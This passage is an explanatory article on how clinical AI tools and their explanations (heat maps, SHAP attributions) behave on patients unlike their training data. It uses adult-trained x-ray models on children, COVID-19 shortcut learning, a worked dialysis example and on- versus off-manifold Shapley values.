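# AI explanations on cases outside the training data, and clinicians' trust in them

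## What counts as a case outside the training data, and what is an explanation?

Clinical decision support tools take in a patient's data and give a clinician advice, such as a likely diagnosis or a risk score. Early tools applied hand-written rules, but many newer ones use machine learning. Their developers fit a statistical model to thousands of past cases and then apply it to new patients. These models can be very accurate, but they often consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read, so developers add an explanation to each output. The explanation may be a coloured patch on an x-ray or a list of the blood values that raised a risk score.

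The output and the explanation both depend on those past cases. For a patient unlike them, the advice may be wrong. The explanation can also describe the model's calculation correctly but make no sense to a doctor, or read well but be false.

### A child's x-ray and an adult model

For example, a four-year-old might have a fever and a cough, and her hospital runs her chest x-ray through a pneumonia model trained only on images of adults. The doctor sees a prediction ("pneumonia"), a confidence figure (say 95%) and a heat map, a colour overlay marking the regions of the image that supposedly drove the output. The doctor gets no hint that the training images included no children.

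Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this test in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*. They built a pneumonia model from 32,088 adult x-rays and tested it on 5,856 x-rays of children aged one to five. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in children. As their title suggests, they count this as a success, and it is a fair result for a model trained only on adults. But the model still misranks about 18 in 100 pairs of pneumonia and healthy images in children, compared with 5 in adults.

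A commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, did better. It was trained on 262,445 adult x-rays, and Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested it on 958 children aged two to fourteen in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. The software checks for ten findings and shows a map and a score from 0 to 100 for each. Its AUC was 0.94 (one author is affiliated with Lunit), so a model can still perform well on patients unlike those in its training data. But the adult cut-off was too low for the children. In adults the software counts any score above 15 as a finding, while the best cut-off for the children was 44.5, so a score of 30 that is positive for an adult is better read as negative for a child. With the adult cut-off, the tool flagged 309 children, 134 of whom had no relevant disease.

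### Four ways to leave the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range and mix of cases it learned from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) case, or unfamiliar case, is a type of case that is absent or nearly absent from the training data. A patient's case can be OOD in at least four ways.

A case can fall outside the training data because the disease is new. *From Hume to Wuhan*, an essay on induction and COVID-19 models, gives the example of a pre-pandemic model that predicts tuberculosis, asthma or pneumonia and so could not identify COVID-19. Doctors misdiagnosed early patients too, but they could notice that the changes on a CT scan matched no known viral pneumonia, which a model limited to a fixed list of diseases cannot do. The disease may also be new only to the model. The study by Agarwal and colleagues included a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a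 bone cancer, in a rib. The tool marked the right spot, scored it 73 and labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule (filled-in lung, scarring and a small lump), the closest labels on its list.

A case can also fall outside the training data when the disease is familiar but the patient belongs to a group that the data barely cover. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses a child's chest x-ray as its example of an image that is out-of-distribution relative to adult x-rays. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in public imaging datasets, which is under 1%. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports a share of under 1% to about 3% in the large public chest x-ray collections. Erdman and colleagues also trained models on four adult datasets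 to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on healthy children. The models gave more false alarms for younger children, because a small child's heart is normally large relative to the chest.

Imaging models trained on adults often perform worse on children. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies that tested adult models on children. All but two reported worse performance, and results were worst for children aged two and under. Newer models show the same problem. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) compared eight models, six of them foundation models (large models with broad prior training). AUC fell by more than 0.10 for every model. The best model fell from about 0.92 in adults to just under 0.80 in children, and another fell from 0.81 to 0.39, which is worse than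 guessing. The adult and child images came from different datasets, though, so age may not explain the whole drop.

Cases can also become unfamiliar when equipment changes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women in the UK. It called back 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. Time had a similar effect. The team had set the system's threshold on 2016 data. At two London services in 2023, the system called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team had to reset the threshold. The patient's chart may give no clue that such a case is unfamiliar, because the difference can lie in the machine.

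The last way a case can fall outside the training data is by combining ordinary findings in an unusual way. An invented example is a man with wires from an old heart operation, emphysema, a hernia and a fresh pneumonia. A training set may hold plenty of images of each finding but none of all four together. Simple counting suggests that such gaps are common. Thirty yes-or-no findings allow about a billion combinations, while even a large training set has a few hundred thousand images. Most of those combinations never occur in a living person, but some of the ones that do will be missing. Whether the model reads such an image correctly probably depends on whether it learned each finding separately or learned which findings usually occur together. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* lists seven factors that can make an image unfamiliar, and combinations are not among them.

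An edge case is a rare or atypical case, and it can sit well inside the training distribution. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested rare findings and unfamiliar ones separately. Entrants trained on 142,928 chest x-rays. One task covered 30 labelled findings, and the organisers put the rarest in a group below 0.1%, which in a dataset of that size is still about 140 images. The other task covered six findings for which entrants had no labelled examples. One of the six was scoliosis, a curved spine, which is not a rare condition, so an unfamiliar case need not be rare either. The best entries reached a mean average precision (a ranking score where 1 is perfect) of 0.585 on the labelled findings and 0.432 on the unlabelled ones. The two tasks covered different findings, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much unfamiliarity lowers performance.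 Even with labelled examples, accuracy fell as the findings got rarer.

### Why the model still gives a confident answer

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It computes a raw score *z* for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for the four-year-old's x-ray are 4 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy. Softmax then gives pneumonia a score of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. Raw scores of 14 and 11, or −6 and −9, would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The formula doesn't measure how far the image is from the training images, and the classifier has no option for "neither of these". An input far from the training data can therefore still get a high softmax score, as *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*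 points out.

Some tools, such as Lunit's, score each finding separately and could in principle give every finding a low score. They don't always do so, as the rib tumour's score of 73 shows.

Confidence figures are unreliable on familiar cases too. Dong and colleagues found that several entries ranked images well but gave percentages that did not match how often the findings were present. A blurred or borderline image of a familiar kind can also produce a low figure, so identifying unfamiliar cases takes separate detection methods.

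### Four kinds of explanation

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians and other users tried explanations from decision support tools. Most explanations in use are of four kinds.

Attribution scores (or feature attributions) assign each input a contribution to the model's output. The best-known are Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all subsets of the other inputs and are commonly computed with the SHAP software. The clinician typically sees a bar chart showing, for example, that a high lactate level raises the predicted risk of sepsis and a normal blood pressure lowers it.

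Heat maps, also called saliency maps, provide a similar explanation for images. A popular method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal signals to estimate which regions contributed most to a given label, and colours them in.

Similar cases are past patients whose data resemble the current patient's, usually shown with their outcomes. One tool in the review uses similar cases to predict whether breast cancer will return, and adds SHAP charts. When a patient is unlike those in the training data, even the most similar past case may be very different.

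Written reasons are explanations in sentences. A language model can produce them, as in GutGPT, a tool for judging the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding that combines a language model with a conventional risk model.

Clinicians have not tested these four kinds of explanation equally. Gambetti and colleagues count SHAP in 12 of the 31 studies, heat maps of the Grad-CAM family in four, and LIME, another attribution method, in three. Similar cases and written reasons appear in only a handful. The studies are also small. They had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more. If 12 of 16 participants like an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such clinicians who would like it runs from about 48% to 93%.

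Participants were favourable in 20 of the studies and neutral in the other 11. The review sorts studies by explanation method, evaluation design and barriers to adoption, but not by whether the patients resembled those in the model's training data, so we can't tell from its totals how clinicians react to an explanation of the four-year-old's x-ray.

### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. When Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues drew heat maps for the children's x-rays, the maps highlighted a median of 8.7% of the area outside the chest, where no doctor would look for pneumonia. Training the model with the chest separated from its surroundings cut the figure to 2.3%. A map that highlights the area outside the chest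 is implausible, but if it is also faithful, it is useful because it shows that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. A map can also be plausible but unfaithful, highlighting the lung when something else determined the score, and a doctor can't tell this from the map.

Developers and clinicians can also want different things from an explanation. One study in the review asked 112 clinicians and developers about a tool that predicts a complication of bleeding around the brain. The developers cared about interpreting the model, and the clinicians wanted clinically plausible results.

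Neither quality makes the prediction right. The map of the ten-year-old's rib pointed at a real abnormality, and all three labels were wrong.

Clinical intelligibility is whether a clinician can connect an explanation to the patient's condition and act on it. A faithful explanation may lack it. In another study that Gambetti and colleagues cover, 63 clinicians judged predictions of how much blood a patient would need in chest surgery. They saw the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and a clinical explanation. The version with the clinical explanation received significantly higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and acceptance. The added words did not make the chart more faithful, so they probably made it intelligible, although the ratings measure intelligibility only indirectly.

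### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief that the tool will serve well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, and measuring it means looking at decisions. A cardiology study in the same review shows the difference. Clinicians used a tool that predicts ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm, and explains its predictions with LIME. The explanations raised their confidence but did not change their decisions. The review does not describe the patients in this study or the blood-ordering study as unfamiliar to the model.

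Over-reliance is following wrong advice, for example if the four-year-old is healthy but the doctor prescribes antibiotics because of the 95% prediction. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, for example if she does have pneumonia but the doctor dismisses the prediction because the heat map highlights the child's shoulder. A questionnaire about trust would not detect either error.

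## How can an explanation be accurate and still make no clinical sense?

An explanation describes the calculation behind a model's output, but a clinician usually reads it as a statement about the patient. Suppose a chart shows that a high lactate level raised the predicted risk of sepsis, and the doctor takes this to mean that the patient's lactate is a bad sign. If the patient resembles those in the training data, the doctor is usually right, because the model learned its weight for lactate from such patients. If not, the doctor can be wrong even though the chart describes the calculation accurately.

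### An invented example: the dialysis patient

Suppose a hospital uses a simple model to predict whether a patient will die during the admission. The model adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of death, which a standard formula converts into a risk. The average patient in the training data has log-odds of −2.5, or a risk of about 8%. One input is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Its mean in the training data is 1.0 mg/dL, and every extra mg/dL adds 0.4 to the log-odds.

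For a linear model like this one, the most common version of the Shapley value reduces to a short formula, given by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here β is the input's weight, x is the patient's value and μ is the mean.

Now a man on dialysis arrives with a creatinine of 8.0 and average values for everything else. His attribution for creatinine is 0.4 × (8.0 − 1.0) = 2.8. That brings his log-odds to −2.5 + 2.8 = 0.3, and his predicted risk to

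$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} \approx 57\%$$

The doctor sees a chart with a single long bar for creatinine. The bar is accurate, because creatinine accounts for the whole rise from 8% to 57%. But a creatinine of 8.0 is usual for this man, whose kidneys failed years ago and who is now on dialysis. The training data included no dialysis patients. Among the patients in that data, a high creatinine often meant that the kidneys were failing at the time, which is dangerous, and the model extends that relationship to 8.0.

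If a routine dialysis session brought the patient's creatinine down to 3.0, the attribution would shrink to 0.8 and the predicted risk would fall to about 15%, even though whatever brought him into hospital would be no better.

Real scoring systems make a similar mistake. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Intensive Care Unit Scoring Systems' Performance* (El-wadia, Karim and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 studies of the standard scores that intensive care units use to predict death. In the studies that reported the ratio, actual deaths among dialysis patients were 48% to 92% of the number predicted. The lowest figures came from groups of only 73 and 57 patients. The scores still ranked dialysis patients by risk fairly well, with pooled AUCs of 0.80 to 0.83, but they generally overestimated that risk. Dialysis patients do die more often than others (18% against 8.4% in the largest study),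 so it is reasonable for the scores to predict a higher risk for them, but the predictions were too high.

These are simple point scores, and the review didn't test explanations. Dialysis patients make up 1% to 9% of intensive care admissions, so they are probably edge cases for these scores rather than fully out-of-distribution.

### The model used the wrong evidence

An explanation can accurately describe a model's calculation and still make no clinical sense, because the calculation itself makes none. The best-documented case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups trained models to detect the disease on chest x-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what they relied on.

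As was common at the time, the training x-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. The 408 with the disease came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, while the 112,120 without it came from a single hospital in the United States. Any visible difference between the sources therefore separated the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs. When the team tested the models on x-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. The Spanish x-rays differed from the training data because of where they came from, not because they showed a new disease.

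The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an x-ray, and arrows that someone had drawn on the published figures. A side marker is not a sign of disease, so a doctor might conclude that the heat map was broken. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by swapping the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and a marker typical of the healthy images lowered them. Swapping the markers also changed the prediction more than swapping random patches of the same size. So the heat maps were accurate, at least for the markers, and the model was wrong to rely on them.

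These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. But the underlying problem, shortcut learning, isn't confined to COVID-19, and more data doesn't necessarily fix it, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

Better data can help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that one public COVID-19 collection contained shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals did not. One of those three, the Spanish collection BIMCV, overlaps with data that DeGrave and colleagues had used. They had combined its COVID-19 images with healthy images from another archive in the same region, and their models also did poorly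 on outside data. A collection without shortcuts can probably still produce them when developers combine it with another.

### The true disease has no label

A model can also rely on sensible evidence but have no output for the correct diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues started from a public dataset with 14 labelled chest conditions and had to add a fifteenth output for COVID-19. Without it, the model could only have scored a COVID-19 patient on the other 14, and any explanation would have been about one of those.

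People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the model gave this output rather than another, as Holm notes in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023). For a classifier, the only alternatives are the other labels it can give. A heat map for pneumonia may correctly mark a cloudy patch of lung, and the patch may look more like pneumonia than like anything else the model has a label for, but this isn't evidence against a disease it has no label for.

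Suppose the four-year-old whose x-ray got raw scores of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy actually has a third disease. The developers add a label for it without changing the rest of the network, and the new label gets a raw score of 6. The softmax formula now gives pneumonia a probability of 12%, down from 95%. But pneumonia's raw score is still 4, and Grad-CAM normally works from the raw score, so the heat map for pneumonia is unchanged even though pneumonia is no longer the model's diagnosis.

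The ten-year-old's rib tumour is a real example of this. The tool had no label for it, so an explanation could only have been about labels it had, such as "nodule" and "fibrosis".

### The input stands for something else, or nobody measured it

Many inputs to a clinical model are proxies for something else. Creatinine, for example, usually indicates how well the kidneys work. In a dialysis patient, whose kidneys do little or nothing, it instead indicates muscle mass, because muscle produces it.

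The change of meaning can even reverse the direction of the effect. *Changes in pre‐haemodialysis serum creatinine levels over 2 years and long‐term survival* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed 10,299 Korean patients on long-term haemodialysis. Those whose creatinine fell by at least 1 mg/dL over two years had a 33% higher rate of death than those whose level stayed stable, after adjustment for other factors. Those whose creatinine rose by that much had a 12% lower rate. The study looked at slow changes in stable outpatients, so it can't be used to set the correct weight for the hospital model. But it shows that a positive weight for creatinine, which is sensible for most patients, can have the wrong sign for patients on long-term haemodialysis.

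A less extreme version of this problem affects people with weak kidneys who are not on dialysis. El-wadia and colleagues compare two patients who both arrive in intensive care with a creatinine of 2.4. The first patient's level is normally 1.2, so it has doubled, which indicates acute kidney injury. The second patient's is normally 2.1, so it has barely changed. A score that uses only the current value treats the two patients the same, and a correct explanation of that score would too.

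When a value is missing, an attribution can also describe the calculation exactly and still mislead clinicians. A model usually needs a number for every input, so the software often fills in a typical value when nobody has ordered a test. Suppose the invented hospital model also uses lactate, with a mean of 2.0 mmol/L and a weight of 0.5, and nobody has measured the dialysis patient's lactate. If the software fills in the mean, the attribution is 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0, and lactate appears irrelevant when it is unknown. If the software fills in a healthy value of 1.0 instead, the attribution is −0.5 and the predicted risk drops from 57% to 45%. The chart then shows a reassuring lactate result from a test that never took place.

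Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about a hypothetical tool that recommends drug doses. The physicians expected errors from typing mistakes in the medical record and from facts the record doesn't capture, such as physical examination findings or a patient's social situation. An attribution chart can't reveal these missing facts, because it divides the output among only the inputs the model has. For example, if a doctor notices that a patient is confused but confusion isn't an input, the chart has no bar for it.

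*To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that the factors in an explanation cause the outcome, when the model has only found correlations. A doctor who took the creatinine bar to show a cause and not a proxy might try to lower the patient's creatinine. Dialysis would do that and the predicted risk would fall, but if the patient wasn't due for a session, it wouldn't treat the illness.

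### The comparison patient is the wrong one

An attribution is always relative to a baseline. In the formula from Chen and colleagues, the baseline is the mean μ, so the bar of 2.8 means "2.8 more than for a patient with average creatinine". If developers choose a different baseline, the bar changes. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that the same prediction can have many different Shapley values, depending on how the method uses the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

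In the study by Kang and colleagues, patients with stable levels had an average creatinine of about 10 mg/dL. The table below gives three explanations of the same prediction for the invented patient, comparing him with the average patient in the training data, an average dialysis patient, and himself on an ordinary day.

| Comparison | Creatinine in the comparison (mg/dL) | Predicted risk in the comparison | Attribution for his creatinine of 8.0 | His predicted risk |
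|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient in the training data | 1.0 | 8% | +2.8 | 57% |
| Average dialysis patient | 10.0 | 75% | −0.8 | 57% |
| This patient's usual state | 8.0 | 57% | 0 | 57% |

All three attributions are correct. In the top row creatinine is the whole reason for the alarm, in the middle row it is mildly reassuring, and in the bottom row it makes no difference. A nephrologist would probably find the bottom row the most sensible, since this man's creatinine hasn't changed. But the predicted risk is 57% in every row. A better comparison makes the chart easier to understand but doesn't correct the bad prediction. It might even make matters worse, if a sensible chart stops the doctor from questioning the 57%.

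Comparing a patient with their usual state also requires a past value, but none of the intensive care scores that El-wadia and colleagues reviewed uses the patient's own baseline creatinine. Only one records whether the patient is on long-term dialysis.

Another version of the Shapley value, which might seem to solve the problem, can give credit to inputs that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues call its attributions "true to the data" because it takes account of how inputs vary together, and so spreads credit among related ones. They contrast these with attributions that are "true to the model", which give credit only to inputs that the model uses. In a test on survey data from 25,535 Americans, the "true to the data" version gave credit to body mass index in a model that did not use it, because body mass index correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues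 prefer "true to the model" attributions for explaining a particular model's decision and "true to the data" attributions for scientific discovery, such as searching for genes that affect a cancer drug.

An explanation that is true to the data normally reflects the training data, and relationships among patients with working kidneys are a poor guide to a man on dialysis. So although this version sounds closer to what a clinician wants, neither version would make clinical sense in the example. Attributions can also become unstable far from the training data, but that is a separate problem, since those in the example were calculated exactly.

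### What clinicians say they can use

An explanation can also make no clinical sense even when the case is familiar. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool that would detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. They showed each clinician a SHAP display for an imaginary patient, which listed measurements from a PET/CT scan, such as the amount of fat in the torso and the state of particular muscles.

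Seven of the 13 clinicians considered an explanation essential. Seven also said at first that they were familiar with the listed features, but several of them turned out to recognise little more than the names. Ten said the display would not let them judge the tool's recommendation, including oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to act on the alert. The two who said it would were both nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but do not usually treat the patients.

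That study used an imaginary patient and nobody made a treatment decision, so the interviews show only whether clinicians thought they could use the display. Still, ten out of 13 is a poor result for a tool whose developers planned for explanations from the start.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed participants a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists three main factors behind each warning. Each participant saw explanations from two methods for each of two patients. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the factors from the other method did.

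The disagreement bothered the participants less than one might expect. They mostly saw an alert as a reason to go and examine the patient, and six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. Ten wanted explanations to include information they could act on, such as the trend in breathing rate or blood pressure, instead of routine figures such as length of stay. One senior nurse pointed out that everyone already knows patients who stay longer have more complications. An explanation that cites length of stay may well be accurate about what raised the score, but a nurse can't act on it.

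Nine participants wanted the patient's history and other illnesses alongside the explanation. Three said that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said of information out of context, "It is sufficient to make me less certain". For the dialysis patient, a line showing creatinine steady at 8.0 for a year, next to the word "dialysis", would give the doctor more information than the bar of 2.8.

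Clinicians' calm about conflicting explanations may not carry over to patients unlike those in the training data. Rahman and colleagues took their examples from the model's training and test data and deliberately chose cases in which the alert was right. A clinician can ignore an odd explanation without harm when the alert is correct. The study can't show what the same clinicians would do if the alert were wrong and the odd explanation were the only clue. The researchers call for research on predictions that conflict with clinicians' reasoning.

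*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations help clinicians understand a model when they match how clinicians reason. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants likewise linked trust to agreement with their own view of the patient. But a developer who optimises for agreement will get plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model. The side markers in the COVID-19 heat maps matched nobody's reasoning, yet they were the most informative thing about those models.

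### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot assure a doctor that an individual decision is right. Holm, who defends explanations, sets out their argument and the related objections.

One objection to heat maps is that they leave an "interpretability gap". A heat map shows which region mattered to the model, but not what about the region mattered. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to fluid, to the texture of the image or to the edge of an electrode. The doctor has to fill in the reason, and people tend to fill in the one they already believe, so a doctor who suspects pneumonia is likely to read the map as confirming it.

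Critics also object that most explanations come from a second, simpler calculation run after the prediction, and that the resulting explanation may not match how the model reached its output. This problem doesn't affect the dialysis example, because a linear model is simple enough to explain exactly, but it does affect large neural networks.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely on thorough testing of the whole system in as many different populations as possible. Holm calls this the Validation View. Its supporters compare AI models to drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

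The comparison works well for familiar patients but less well for unfamiliar ones, because a trial mainly supports using a drug in people like those who took part. The intensive care scores performed well in the general population for which researchers developed them but overestimated deaths among dialysis patients. Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly answer that someone should have tested the scores on dialysis patients too. But no one can test a model on every kind of patient in advance, and certainly not on patients with a disease that doesn't exist yet.

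Holm has two replies. The first is that simplified models can explain things well, as the ideal gas law does in physics, so an approximate explanation isn't necessarily false. The second is that some decisions belong partly to the patient. If a system recommends removing both breasts to treat a cancer, the patient will want to know why, and "the system is very accurate" is a poor answer. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that current methods provide reliable ones.

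For unfamiliar cases, an explanation that looks odd is a useful warning. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should use explanation methods before any clinical deployment, partly because testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray beam through the body in images from both datasets. If either one correlates with COVID-19 at every hospital, a model that relies on it will pass tests at other hospitals for the wrong reason. The heat maps could reveal problems that accuracy figures alone would not.

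This reply and the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues are more compatible than they look. DeGrave and colleagues were researchers studying many images to judge a model, and Holm notes that critics of bedside explanations accept that explanations are useful in development. The dispute is about a doctor looking at the explanation for a single patient.

An odd explanation probably still carries some information. Suppose that 10% of a tool's predictions are wrong, and that the explanation looks odd for 40% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented, and neither DeGrave and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues measured them. Out of 1,000 predictions, 40 wrong ones and 90 right ones would come with an odd explanation, so an odd explanation would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 31%. A sensible-looking explanation would lower it only to 7%. On these numbers,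 an odd explanation is a good reason to check the prediction again, but a sensible one gives little reassurance. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) similarly argues that explanations may reveal a model's problems but can't guarantee that it has none.

The 90 false alarms also matter, since the oddness can come from the explanation method itself. *MiMICRI* describes a tool that alters heart scans to show what would change a model's classification. The tool helped medical experts reason about the model, but some of the altered images were anatomically implausible, and one expert objected that real people don't look like that. In the Australian study, the alert was correct even though the explanation method's factors left out the vital sign that triggered it.

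Whether an explanation looks odd also depends on what the reader knows. Anyone can see that a letter R is not a sign of COVID-19. The dialysis patient's chart shows a very high creatinine raising the risk of death, as a doctor would expect in most patients. It looks odd only to someone who knows that he is on dialysis and considers how that affects creatinine. A tired doctor covering an unfamiliar ward at night may do neither, and would then find the chart convincing as well as accurate.

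## Why do attribution scores become unreliable far from the training data?

The dialysis patient's chart was exact because his model only adds up weighted inputs. Many newer clinical models are more complicated, so the software usually estimates each input's contribution to the prediction by running the model on altered versions of the patient. Some of these altered patients could never exist, and nobody trained or tested the model on them. Its outputs for them can be almost anything, and the scores on the chart depend on those outputs.

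### The Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the team and the output as the earnings. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, give the formula as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

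Here N is the set of n inputs, i is the input being scored, and S is any group of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The square bracket is the change in output when i is added to S, and the fraction is the weight given to S.

Suppose a sepsis model takes lactate, creatinine and age as inputs. Lactate's score is its average effect on the output over the six orders in which the inputs can be added. S, the set of inputs added before lactate, is empty in two orders, creatinine alone in one, age alone in one, and both in two. The weights for these sets are therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

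The formula is popular because it is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out. The scores add up to the whole change in output, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores. But all four conditions take v as given. A sepsis model can't run on lactate alone, so someone has to decide what "only lactate is known" means, and the scores depend on that decision.

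### Patients who do not exist

The standard implementation keeps the patient's own values for the inputs in S and takes the rest from another person in the data, chosen at random. It runs the model on the combination, repeats this with other people and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here x_S means the patient's own values, and x′ means the borrowed ones. Researchers call the resulting scores interventional because the method forces inputs to particular values. They also call them off-manifold because the combinations can lie outside the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real cases occur. Chen and colleagues describe this version as "true to the model".

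For example, the patient might be a woman of 84, and the software might take the other values from a woman of 30 who is 20 weeks pregnant. When S contains only age, the model receives data describing a pregnant 84-year-old and returns a risk for her. Combining values from different people is harmless if the inputs are independent, but measurements of the human body rarely are.

This problem is worse for unfamiliar patients. When a patient's values are ordinary, many of the splices that combine her values with other patients' will look like someone in the training data. But if her creatinine is far above any in the training data, every splice that includes it resembles no one in that data, whatever the other values are.

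### Two models that agree on every training case

A small invented example shows how much the splices can matter. A model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the patient is on a ventilator and 0 if not. The second, x₂, is 1 if the patient is sedated and 0 if not. The training hospital sedated every ventilated patient and nobody else, so x₁ always equals x₂, and half of the patients have each value. Two developers build risk scores from this data:

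- Model A = x₁
- Model B = 6x₁ − 5x₂

Both models return 0 for every patient with neither treatment and 1 for every patient with both, so no test on this hospital's patients can distinguish them.

To explain the score of 1 for a ventilated, sedated patient (1,1), the software needs v for four groups of inputs. When only ventilation is known, it sets x₁ to 1 and uses borrowed values for x₂, half of them 0 and half 1. Model B's average score is then 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

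| Known inputs | v for model A | v for model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ventilation | 1 | 3.5 |
| Sedation | 0.5 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half. Under model B, ventilation gets ½(3.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 + 2) = 3, and sedation gets ½(−2 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 3.5) = −2.5. Under model A, ventilation gets 0.5 and sedation gets 0. Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between this patient's score and the average score.

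So two models that give every real patient the same score get very different charts. In Model B's chart, sedation appears to protect patients strongly, although the data contain no evidence about sedation separate from ventilation. The figures of 3.5 and −2 come from hypothetical patients who are awake on a ventilator or sedated without one, and the hospital never had such patients.

The next patient is awake on a ventilator, which is represented as (1,0). Model A returns 1 and model B returns 6, which is six times the highest score either model gave in training.

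Model B is an extreme case. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly, but developers often penalize large weights, which here would lead to 0.5 and 0.5. Frye and colleagues show, however, that the same ambiguity arises whenever the inputs obey a constraint in the training data, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0, because adding any multiple of the constraint to a model doesn't change its output on real cases. Model B is model A plus 5(x₁ − x₂).

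### Comparing only with realistic patients

Frye and colleagues propose borrowing the missing values only from people who match the patient on the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

Researchers call the resulting scores on-manifold, or conditional, and Chen and colleagues describe them as "true to the data". In the example, everyone on a ventilator is also sedated, so when only ventilation is known, the borrowed value for sedation is always 1. Both models then output 1 when either input is known and 0.5 when neither is. Ventilation gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and sedation gets the same. The two models now have identical charts, and the impossible patients do not affect the scores.

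To measure how often splicing misleads, Frye and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly. A case was an outlier because its first five inputs disagreed with the other 15, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five got the five highest scores.

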